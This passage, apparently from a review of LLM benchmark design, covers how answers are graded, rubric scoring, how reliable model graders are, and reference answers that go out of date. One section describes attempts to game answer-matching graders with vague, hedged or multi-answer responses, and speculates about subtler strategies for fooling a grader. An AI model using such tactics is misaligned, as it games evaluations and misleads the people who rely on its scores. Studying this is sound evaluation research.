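A response that hedges is still graded correct if it commits to the right answer, but a model can't gain by listing several guesses. Otherwise, a model that assigns a 50% probability to one name and 30% to another could raise its chance of being graded correct from 50% to 80% by giving both.

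The prompt also lets a response leave out anything that the question already implies, so "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" when the question asks for a city. If the reference answer gives both the number and the title of a television episode, either is enough. A misspelled name counts as correct if it clearly refers to the same person. The prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but one of its examples inconsistently accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m.

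Haas and colleagues later changed two of these rules for SimpleQA Verified. The grader now scores only the part of a response that directly answers the question. It also has clearer instructions for responses that hedge among several candidate answers, and some of these responses now count as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. The grader did worse when they checked it using a third person's answers to 1,000 questions. It marked 56 answers wrong, but 15 of those were right. Those 15 were only about 1.6% of the right answers, but more than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, many of its answers that are marked wrong could be grader errors.

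Three grades allow a test to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, but the scoring formula has to support this. If a model gives *c* correct and *i* incorrect responses and leaves *n* questions unattempted, its F1-score is

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator of the F1-score whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1-score. A model with a score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of nine points, a guess raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

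### Answers that are lists

Some questions ask for a complete list, such as the songs nominated for a prize. A single grade for the whole list doesn't show how much of it is right, and a language model given the response and the reference list together tends to accept the response if most of its items look plausible.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) grades each element of a list answer separately. Its test has 9,045 questions written by people, with three to ten elements in each reference answer. A program splits the response and the reference answer into elements and measures the word overlap between each element of one and each element of the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap, and a language model decides whether each pair matches. Unpaired elements of the response count as wrong. If both lists have ten elements, the language model judges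 ten pairs instead of 100.

Word overlap only determines which elements are compared. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" share one word, which is usually enough to pair them, and the language model can then mark them as the same team. The final score is the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's elements that are right) and recall (the share of the reference elements that the response contains). If the reference answer has three songs and a response gives two of them plus two wrong ones, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and the F1-score is 57%.

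The method's grades closely matched those of people, who graded 3,313 elements by hand. The correlation between human and automatic F1-scores was 0.965, and the pairing step was right 99.7% of the time. For ordered lists, the program pairs elements by position. This can be harsh, because a response that omits the first of eight names but gets the rest right will have every name in the wrong place.

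Another solution is to ask for one number that depends on the whole list. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* does this with olympiad problems. One original problem asks for all integers with a certain property, and the answer is "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The revised version asks how many such integers there are from 2 to 2,000, which is 1,009. A program can easily grade this number, and a model is unlikely to guess it. But a model that finds all but one of the integers gets no credit.

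### How often do graders make mistakes?

AnswerAutoGrader, from the same study, is a prompt that has Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with the reference answer. The model must ignore the reasoning, give no partial credit, and reject any solution that has no clear final answer. It must also try to prove that the two answers are equal before concluding that they differ, which should reduce false rejections.

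On 800 solutions that experts also graded, AnswerAutoGrader rejected 8 of 525 right answers (1.5%) and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones (0.4%). Errors at these rates would shrink the measured gap in accuracy between any two models by only about 2%. All the solutions came from two strong models, one of them Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the error rates may be higher for models that present their answers less clearly.

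*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested many graders on the same 2,000 responses to reasoning questions. Half of the responses were right, so random grading would score 50%. Given the reference answer, GPT-4o mini graded 93% of responses correctly and gpt-oss-120b 96%, while the rule-based program Math-Verify graded 67% correctly. Graders were less accurate on short text answers than on multiple-choice responses. For example, gpt-oss-120b graded 91% of the short text answers correctly, compared with 99% of the multiple-choice responses. GPT-4o graded 93% of specific text answers correctly, but only 85% of those where it had to compare meanings. Graders also tended to reject answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference answer.

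Without the reference answer, most graders lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B fell from 96% to 79%. This experiment strongly supports giving graders the reference answer, because it covered a dozen models and changed only whether they saw that answer. The human grading of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond did not isolate that change.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five good graders had split three to two. The best graders were right on 88% of these and GPT-4o on 73%. Because 71% of the responses were wrong, a grader that rejected all of them would have scored 71%, almost as well as GPT-4o. The five graders used to select the responses were also at a disadvantage, since at least two of them must be wrong on any three-to-two split.

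Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different test, also called *VerifyBench*, to compare models trained for grading with general models on 3,989 science questions. The specialised xVerify-9B-C graded about 91% of answers correctly but accepted only 85% to 89% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 94% of correct answers but graded only 84% of all answers correctly, which implies that it also accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. When it was allowed to write up to 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of eight, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 76% of correct answers.

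Short factual answers are easier to grade than long scientific solutions. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people graded 400 short responses without seeing Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades. Agreement, measured by κ (a statistic similar to π), was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. Agreement was lowest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, probably because some of its reference answers are ambiguous.

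*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that a person and a model grader agreed on 59 of 60 responses, and that disagreements tended to involve long, partly correct answers. Even the tone of a grader's instructions can affect its marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) found in an experiment with long exam answers that a short preamble asking for a "strict grader" made the marks of 14 out of 17 open-weight models unusable. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

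### Responses written to fool the grader

These error rates come from models that were trying to answer the question. A model could instead try to get a match by writing something vague or giving several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and their grading prompt may allow it, because it permits additional correct answers but tells the grader not to check correctness.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested ways to game answer matchers on GPQA Diamond. One prompt told the answering models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, to sound confident, stay vague and include several answers if unsure. It gave an example answer in which Spain's capital "is said to be Madrid" but Barcelona is also mentioned. Another prompt asked for answers of 10 to 15 sentences. The matchers gave these responses lower marks than ordinary ones. They were more lenient when scoring on a continuous scale than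 when marking answers right or wrong.

This is reassuring, but the test was mild. The first prompt also told the models that they didn't need to be accurate, so they may have lost marks on questions they could have answered correctly. A model that was better at gaming the grader would answer plainly when it could answer correctly and be vague only when it couldn't. Training a model to score well with a particular grader could also reveal weaknesses in the grader that nobody would think to target with a prompt.

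### Where one reference answer is not enough

Answer matching assumes that all right answers mean the same thing. One SimpleQA question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition. It was there in both 2014 and 2015, so even a capable grader will reject one year if its reference answer gives only the other. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders inherit such gaps from their reference answers, and that they can also miss correct answers that are less specific or cover only part of a question. Averaging the verdicts of several graders doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete reference answer.

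If a question has two or three distinct right answers, the item can list them all. This list is much shorter than a list of spellings, since the language model that grades the response can recognize different wordings. A writer model can draft the list, along with examples of responses that are too vague. If the list might be incomplete, it is safer to rewrite the question, for example by asking for the first year the car was shown.

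Some responses are easier to check directly than to compare with a stored answer. If a task asks for a graph that contains a cycle, for example, a program can look for the cycle, whereas deciding whether two large graphs have the same structure can be hard. Running code on test cases also reveals more than comparing it with a stored solution. There is no comparable program for checking translations or summaries, and two good versions of either may share few words, so graders usually score them against a rubric.

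## What is gained and lost by asking for long answers?

A short item about the height of Everest gives no credit for explaining why sources disagree, but a long item can ask for the explanation directly:

> A reader has seen 8,844 m, 8,848 m and 8,849 m given as the height of Mount Everest. In no more than 150 words, explain where each figure comes from and which one to use today.

Some long-answer questions test whether a model can combine several facts and give reasons. Others test planning, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest, or completeness, meaning that the response leaves out nothing the reader needs. Scores for completeness and accuracy can differ widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used physician-written criteria to grade the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results for health questions. The summaries earned 54%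 of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness, perhaps partly because they averaged 283 words.

No single reference answer can represent all the good responses to a question that asks for a long answer. One response about Everest's height might mention the 1954 survey, and another might explain why Chinese surveyors left out the snow. Both can be right without meaning the same thing, so the question needs a rubric instead of a reference answer.

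### From a good answer to a score

The writer of a rubric lists what a good response must contain and turns each point into a criterion that a grader can answer with yes or no. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. A rubric for the Everest item could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| gives 8,849 m or 8,848.86 m as the height announced in December 2020 | 5 |
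| explains that 8,844 m leaves out the snow and ice | 5 |
| identifies 8,848 m as the height Nepal recognised before 2020 | 3 |
| recommends the 2020 figure for use today | 3 |
| has no more than 150 words | 1 |
| presents 8,844 m as the current official height | −5 |

The grader, usually a language model, checks the response against each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *v*ₖ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, define it, is

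Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ / Σ max(*w*ₖ, 0).

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, here 17. A response that does everything right except identify 8,848 m scores 14/17, or 82%. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, uses the same kind of scoring, with weights from −10 to 10. For example, a response loses 8 points if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

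Tkachenko and colleagues want each criterion to have a clear pass condition, test only one requirement, and make sense without the other criteria or outside sources. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the counterexample of awarding ten points if a summary is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". With this criterion, a grader can't record that a summary is accurate but not engaging. A criterion should also state the correct value. A prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tells the writer model to require that a response "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", not just that it mentions creatinine. The grader then only has to match a short answer, which language models do well.

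Some rubrics also give partial credit within a criterion. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) multiplies a criterion's points by 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, 0 if it omits the point, and −0.5 if it gets the point wrong. A response that met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three scored (1 + 1.5)/7, or 36%. But graders agree more often on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers. The review also recommends a separate set of criteria for each defensible line of argument, because a rubric built around one solution can penalise another that is just as good.

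Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores can reward work that is useless to the reader. For instance, if a response lists the wrong universities, an analysis of their strengths is worth little. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu et al., 2026) therefore weights the factual accuracy of each part of a response by how well that part follows the instructions, so a part that misses the request completely adds nothing to the accuracy score.

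### All or nothing

A stricter method accepts a response only if it meets every criterion. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this method in CL-bench, which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks with an average of 16.6 criteria each. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average across the models was 17.2%. In one drone task, Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use a function that didn't exist but left a required safety call out of its alternative. It met two of four criteria, which would earn 50% if each criterion counted equally but earns zero in CL-bench.

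All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when one omission ruins the result, as a missing safety call might, but less sense when the criteria differ in importance. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party using conflicting emails, listings and schedules. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 received the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice, which the request required.

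The method also magnifies grading errors. If a grader judges each of ten criteria correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so it would fail about 40% of perfect responses. It would pass a response with one fault only about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹), because it would have to miss that fault and judge the other nine criteria correctly. Nearly all the errors are therefore good responses marked as failures, and the measured gap between two models shrinks to less than two-thirds of the true gap. If each criterion earned equal partial credit instead, the same grader would shrink the gap by only 10%.

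For 16.6 criteria, the probability that every verdict is right falls to 43%, so grading errors may explain part of the low scores on CL-bench. The true probability is probably higher than the formula gives, because one misreading can affect several criteria and errors are therefore probably not independent. Even so, when Koc and colleagues repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

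A threshold is a compromise between the two methods. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. A response that meets *s* criteria receives max(0, *s* − 9)/21 of the credit, so it earns nothing for meeting nine or fewer, 5% for meeting ten, and 52% for meeting 20. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9% by this formula.

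The threshold of ten came from physicians' own responses to 285 of the cases, which met an average of only 10.2 criteria when other physicians graded them. Physicians judged that models met more than half the criteria on a different sample. A busy physician writes only what seems necessary, whereas a response scores well on a long rubric by mentioning everything, so the models' results probably don't mean that they are better doctors. HealthBench Professional, a later test built on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), but a word limit in the question is a simpler remedy.

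### How well do graders apply a rubric?

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Question writers can therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing details, but these gaps and ambiguities explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

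Language models do well by this standard. Agnoli and colleagues repeated HealthBench's check of its grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1-scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement was 0.71 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.68 among the physicians.

*ClinConsensus* compared 82,500 verdicts by GPT-5.1 with those of two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1's agreement with the two groups, measured by macro-F1, was 0.78 and 0.74, while the groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.77. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, accepting 37% of criteria where the physicians accepted 51% and 54%. A grader this strict can still rank models roughly correctly, but its scores are a poor measure of how many criteria a response meets. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on physicians' verdicts, agreed with both groups more closely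 than GPT-5.1 did.

Agreement is higher when the criteria leave less to professional judgement. Peng, Qi and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), then had two groups of people label the remaining 2,458 and resolved any disagreements. They tested 18 language models as graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the met criteria that a grader identifies correctly and the unmet criteria that it identifies correctly.

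| Material | Average length | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| research reports | 7,100 tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7% | 94.5% |
| records of coding agents' work | 49,400 tokens | GPT-5.4, 89.4% | 90.5% |

The graders erred mainly by accepting partial evidence for a whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Checking several criteria in one call saves money, but on the coding records every model tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model helped, but more votes added little.

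Combining different models is less certain to help. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, which suggests that the models could correct one another. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three language models was less accurate than the best single grader on every set of answers, by up to 14.7 points. Two weaker graders can outvote a better one, so a panel of models needs testing before use.

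Few studies check the final pass or fail given to a whole response. Koc and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, with people on 278 individual criteria and found 89.9% agreement. The people confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, which is a concern when one fail is enough to reject a response. Dou and colleagues had people review GPT-5.1's grading of 100 CL-bench solutions and found it more than 90% accurate. However, the reviewers could see the grader's reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree.

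### Rubrics written by models

Rubrics take a long time to write. For CL-bench, experts spent about 20 hours on each body of material and its tasks and criteria, or some 10,000 hours for all 500. A writer model can draft criteria in seconds, but they are often worse than the ones experts write.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses. They favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Graders that wrote their own rubrics chose the better response about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed implicit requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. *RubricRAG* (2026) also describes model-written rubrics as generic, and reports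 that they improve when the model writing them is shown human rubrics for similar questions.

Experts don't agree closely on rubrics either. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people wrote their own rubrics for business cases and scored responses with them. Two human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 47% of the time, while a score based on a model-written rubric was that close to a human score 40% of the time.

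Tkachenko and colleagues improve model-written rubrics by testing them on sample responses. A language model drafts five rubrics, and a program calculates for each criterion how much more often a stronger model's responses meet it than a weaker model's. The system keeps the draft with the highest average difference. It then adds criteria for requirements in the question that the draft overlooks and for faults in deliberately bad responses. Finally, it removes criteria that clearly favour the weaker model or that an evasive response could meet. The resulting rubrics' rankings of responses aligned 9% better with those of expert rubrics than the best competing method's rankings did.

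This procedure is risky for a benchmark because it assumes in advance which model is better. If the supposedly weaker model is better at some task, the system may delete the criteria that would show this. People should at least review the deleted criteria.

### Letting a model write and grade the whole test

Some systems don't use a separate rubric for each question. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses only two prompts. With the first, a writer model produces a task with a randomly chosen topic, difficulty, style, length and type of user. For general English tasks, these settings allow 9.8 million combinations. With the second, a grader model scores each response on a six-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both jobs. It wrote 500 items per test, which cost about $5 for the English test.

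Pombal and colleagues validated the tests by checking how often they ranked two models in the same order as human judges did. For general tasks, the human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two responses and vote for one. The English test matched the human ranking on 85.7% of pairs, compared with 82.7% for the average score on standard benchmarks. That is a difference of only seven pairs out of the 231 that 22 models form. Combining the standard benchmarks by average rank instead of average score gave 88.7%, better than the generated test. In translation, where professionals supplied the human ranking, the generated tests matched it on 79% of pairs, slightly fewer than specialised metrics applied to human-written texts.

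The grader affected agreement more than the writer model did. Replacing Claude with the small Qwen2.5-7B as grader reduced agreement in English from 85% to 70%, while replacing it only as writer reduced agreement to 78%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* describes BenchBuilder, which uses language models to find challenging prompts in large collections of user queries instead of inventing new ones. A model then grades the responses. The resulting test of 500 prompts, Arena-Hard-Auto, had a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings and separated models three times as well as MT-Bench, an older test.

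Both validations against user votes show that a test predicts which models people prefer, but not that the grader can distinguish true responses from false ones, because voters may also favor a response that is confident but wrong. A test of factual knowledge needs criteria that contain checked values, or at least a reference answer.

### Ending with one checkable value

Benchmark writers can also ask for a long response but grade only its last line. The restaurant task could require "Restaurant:" followed by a name, and the Everest item could end with the current height in metres. A program can easily grade such a line, and the model still has to plan or compare sources.

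In the restaurant task, grading only the name would pass 98% of the attempts. The full rubric passes 29%, or 91% without the requirement to name sources. The name doesn't show whether the agent checked the budget or just picked a plausible restaurant, or whether it did harm along the way. In another ShellBench task, an agent must use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment without disclosing the entry in its reply. Across the benchmark, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion broke a safety criterion.

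Asking for several values recovers some of the lost information. The Everest item could ask for three labelled values: the height of the bare rock, the height Nepal recognised before 2020 and the height announced that year. A program could then check most of the facts in the explanation. But the labels give away part of that explanation, including that someone measured the rock separately. If the item is meant to test whether a model can think of this distinction itself, the grader has to read the full response.

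## What happens when the right answer changes?

*Answer drift* is a change in the right answer after someone has written the item. For example, an item that asks for Everest's current height is easy to grade today, but its reference answer will be wrong if a new survey changes the official height. Drift can affect even a precisely worded item that started with a correct reference answer and a reliable grader, and a reader can't detect it from the item alone.

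### Three causes of answer drift

The most obvious cause is a change in the world, and a single event can make thousands of items wrong at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. It also abolished all 696 districts, which changed every postal address in the country. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built a test of 7,995 items around this reform. One item asks how many provinces and centrally run cities Vietnam has now, so its right answer changed that day.

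The right answer can also change because someone revises a measurement or a record. For example, Everest's official height changed in 2020 because of a new survey.

Finally, editors may change the page that supplied the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran took the lists in ListQA from Wikipedia tables. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs received nominations for a choreography award, and its reference answer has three songs. If an editor later adds a song that the table had left out, the reference answer will no longer match the table, even though the nominations haven't changed.

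In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used language models to write questions about Wikipedia as it changed. A new figure on a page may report a real change, correct an old mistake or introduce a new one, and it is hard to tell which from the text alone. Saving a copy of the source document with the item at least makes it possible to check later what the page contained.

### Why writer models produce such questions

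A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date. If that date is in 2024, a model writing questions from memory will record 63 as the number of provinces in Vietnam. It may also write the question as "How many provinces does Vietnam currently have?" "Currently" was clear in the news reports and web pages the model learned from, because readers could see when they were published, but the finished question has no date.

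A later cutoff doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the training data still contains the old facts. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the Vietnamese reform. When asked which province an old address belonged to, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their responses. When the question included a date after the reform, that share rose to as much as 100%. An old address may itself suggest the old provinces, so the models might do better on other questions. Still, a writer model could make the same mistake when it supplies a reference answer from memory.

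Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, used a test called evolveQA to find a related problem. They collected dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. A language model found details that had changed over time and wrote questions about them, such as how much data a storage device could transfer by a certain method. For each of 12 answering models, the reference answer was the latest one published before that model's knowledge cutoff, so no model lost marks for not knowing about later changes.

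The models chose the current answer in 53% to 76% of multiple-choice items but gave it in only 12% to 51% of free responses. When a free response was outdated, the same model picked the current answer from the options in 32% to 45% of cases, depending on the subject. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have often learned the new fact but fail to recall it without help.

Some of those correct choices were probably guesses, since blind guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time. Options also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's accuracy on the Amazon questions by about 36 points whether or not the fact had changed. The gap between formats is therefore weak evidence that changing facts are especially difficult for models. The Vietnamese results are stronger evidence, because giving a date elicits the new answer without revealing it.

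Outdated answers made up 23% to 54% of free responses in evolveQA and were more common than responses that had never been correct. To detect them, Nakshatri and colleagues gave the grader both the earlier and current answers and had it mark each response as current, outdated or incorrect. Phan and Nguyen also store the old answer with most of the items whose answer changed. Keeping old answers takes little work and makes it possible to tell whether a model is out of date or wrong for some other reason.

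It is safer for a model to write questions from a dated source document than from memory, but the question itself has to state the date. The prompt can ban words such as "current", "latest" and "now" without a date, and a program can search the finished questions for them. The search will miss a question like "Who is the president of Brazil?", where only the present tense shows that the answer depends on the date.

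### The effect on scores

If each answer has the same probability *h* of changing in a year, and changes are permanent, the share of items that are out of date after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If each answer has a 2% chance of changing per year, 5.9% of answers will be outdated after three years and 18% after ten. Lists go out of date faster because, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out, every element has to remain correct. If each element of a ten-element list has the same 2% chance of changing and the changes are independent, 45% of such lists will contain an outdated element after three years.

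Outdated reference answers do more harm than random grading errors because they favour outdated models. Suppose two models take a three-year-old test. One would score 90% against today's answers, and the other would score 90% against the answers from the day the test was written. The grader wrongly marks down the first model whenever its up-to-date answer differs from the stored one.

| Model | True accuracy today | Score on the old test |
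|---|---|---|
| up to date | 90% | 85% |
| three years out of date | 85% | 90% |

The up-to-date model is actually five points more accurate, but it scores five points lower on the test. The reversal will usually be smaller in practice, because real models give a mixture of old and new answers. Even so, 6% of items being outdated is enough to hide or reverse the difference between two strong models.

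### How much of a test goes out of date?

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated five widely used tests had become. They had a language model pick out the questions whose factual answers can change over time. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they searched the web for the current answers, using language models to plan the searches and extract the facts. Another language model compared these answers with the tests' stored answers and with responses from eight models released in 2023 and 2024.

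For example, the 2023 test SelfAware still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. The table gives the published share of time-sensitive questions whose answers are outdated. The last column multiplies that figure by the share of questions that are time-sensitive.

| Test | Release | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of these | Outdated share of the whole test |
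|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

The highest and lowest shares, 64% and 24%, are doubtful because they match, to two decimal places, the shares of Qwen2.5-14B's responses that agreed with the web search on the same two tests. This may be a copying error.

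The figure for BoolQ also conflicts with GPT-4o mini's results. The model's responses agreed with the web search on 78% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17% where they contradicted the stored answer. The response, the search and the stored answer therefore all agreed on 61% of the questions (78% minus 17%), so at most about 39% of the stored answers could be outdated.

Search errors may have inflated the other figures too. People who checked 105 of the retrieved answers found about 90% of them accurate, and a wrong search result would usually look like drift. Even so, a yearly rate of 2% seems realistic for some tests. TruthfulQA's share of outdated answers works out to about 2.3% a year, and TriviaQA's to only 0.1%. Most of this difference arises because TruthfulQA has a higher proportion of time-sensitive questions. In both tests, 37% of those questions had gone out of date.

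Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model lost a mark for an up-to-date answer. On TruthfulQA, this happened to GPT-4o mini on 23% of the time-sensitive questions and to the smaller Llama 3 8B on 8%. That is about 37 and 13 of the test's 817 questions, so outdated reference answers lowered the more knowledgeable model's score by about three percentage points more than the other's.

Giving the answering model an old source document can make it favor outdated answers. BoolQ includes a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's responses agreed with present facts slightly more often than with the stored answers. When the passages were included, its agreement with present facts was 12 points lower than its agreement with the stored answers. An item that includes a passage should therefore ask what the passage states rather than what is true today.

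### How often do answers change?

Some answers change every hour and others never do, so a uniform rate of 2% is a simplification. Suppose that 10% of a test's answers each have a 20% yearly chance of changing and the rest are permanent. The average rate is again 2% in the first year, but only 4.9% of the test will be out of date after three years and 8.9% after ten. Removing the changeable questions, or adding a date to each, would keep the test from going out of date.

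The test maker has to know which questions have answers that might change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sort questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from "within an hour" to "never". They also separate questions whose rate of change is stable from those whose rate depends on circumstances. The US presidency changes hands every few years, so its rate is stable. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all between them.

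RecencyQA, a dataset by Piryani and colleagues, has 4,031 questions. In 2,910 of them, the rate at which the answer changes is classed as stable, and in the other 1,121 it is classed as dependent on circumstances. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question's rate 13 times, and the most common class became the question's label. Three other models then voted on whether the rate was stable. If they voted "stable" but Llama's classifications varied, the researchers counted the rate as dependent on circumstances. Some of the 1,121 questions may just have been hard for Llama to classify.

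Three people classified each of 240 sampled questions, with a short description of the circumstances. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class for 76% of the questions and its stability label for 78%.

Six other models chose the class from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 27B, matched the label 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. These are small or older models, and the labels came from a model, but the results suggest that a writer model's estimate of how long an answer will stay correct needs checking.

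A yes-or-no decision about whether a question is time-sensitive is easier. The model that Jiang and colleagues used for this was right on 90% of a sample of 150 questions and missed none of the time-sensitive ones. Its only mistakes were flagging stable questions, which removes a few usable questions from the test but does not let in any whose answers change.

### Should the question contain a date?

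The simplest remedy is to use only permanent facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the winner of a past election. But this excludes many questions people care about. It also doesn't protect against corrections, because historians and surveyors sometimes revise facts about the past.

Test makers can keep more questions by specifying a date or period, but they disagree about which kinds of time reference are acceptable. Cheng and colleagues accept explicit dates in FACTS Parametric, whereas Wei and colleagues excluded "as of 2023" from SimpleQA because they considered it contrived. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran told the people who wrote ListQA to include a time limit wherever the answer could change. For example, writers have to ask which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024, rather than simply asking for its locations.

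SimpleQA also uses time anchors, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. It rejects "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" but allows the same question about Season 13. The season is part of the story, while "as of 2023" only records when the writer checked the answer. Dates of elections, announcements and openings also fit naturally into a question.

Some facts, such as the number of provinces in a country, have no natural date because they describe a lasting state. Adding a date, as in "How many provinces did Vietnam have on 1 August 2025?", makes the question awkward but gradable. Banning such questions makes a test read better but leaves out many of the facts that change, so for automatic grading it is usually better to accept the awkward date.

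An anchor also has to be precise enough to leave only one right answer. "Who was the US president in 1995?" has one answer, but the same question about 1993 has two, because Bill Clinton took over from George H. W. Bush that January. "As of 2023" has the same problem for anything that changed during 2023.

The position of the date matters too. In the Vietnamese experiment, when the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question) included today's date, 10 of 12 models answering without reasoning still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of responses. When models used reasoning and the question itself included an "as of" phrase, seven of eight never gave only the old province. This comparison used 80 addresses and one run per model. Nakshatri and colleagues also found that stating the current date in the prompt generally didn't help.

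A date in the question helps models a lot, but ordinary users rarely mention one, so a dated question can't measure whether a model will give them an outdated answer. A test for this should ask the same question with and without a date, and grade the undated version against an answer that someone keeps current.

### Generating items from dated databases

A database that records when each fact was true can supply both the anchor and the answer. For example, a row might record that Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDBench, which uses this method.

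The system first looks for columns that together determine the value of another column at any given time. For example, a country and a role determine one name at a time, although the name changes over the years. The system then writes a database query with a condition on the dates, choosing among 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other begins. Running the query gives the reference answer, and GPT-4o turns the query into a question in ordinary language.

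One such question asks which Brazilian president left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January 2019 according to the database. When someone adds a new president to the database, rerunning the queries updates the answers.

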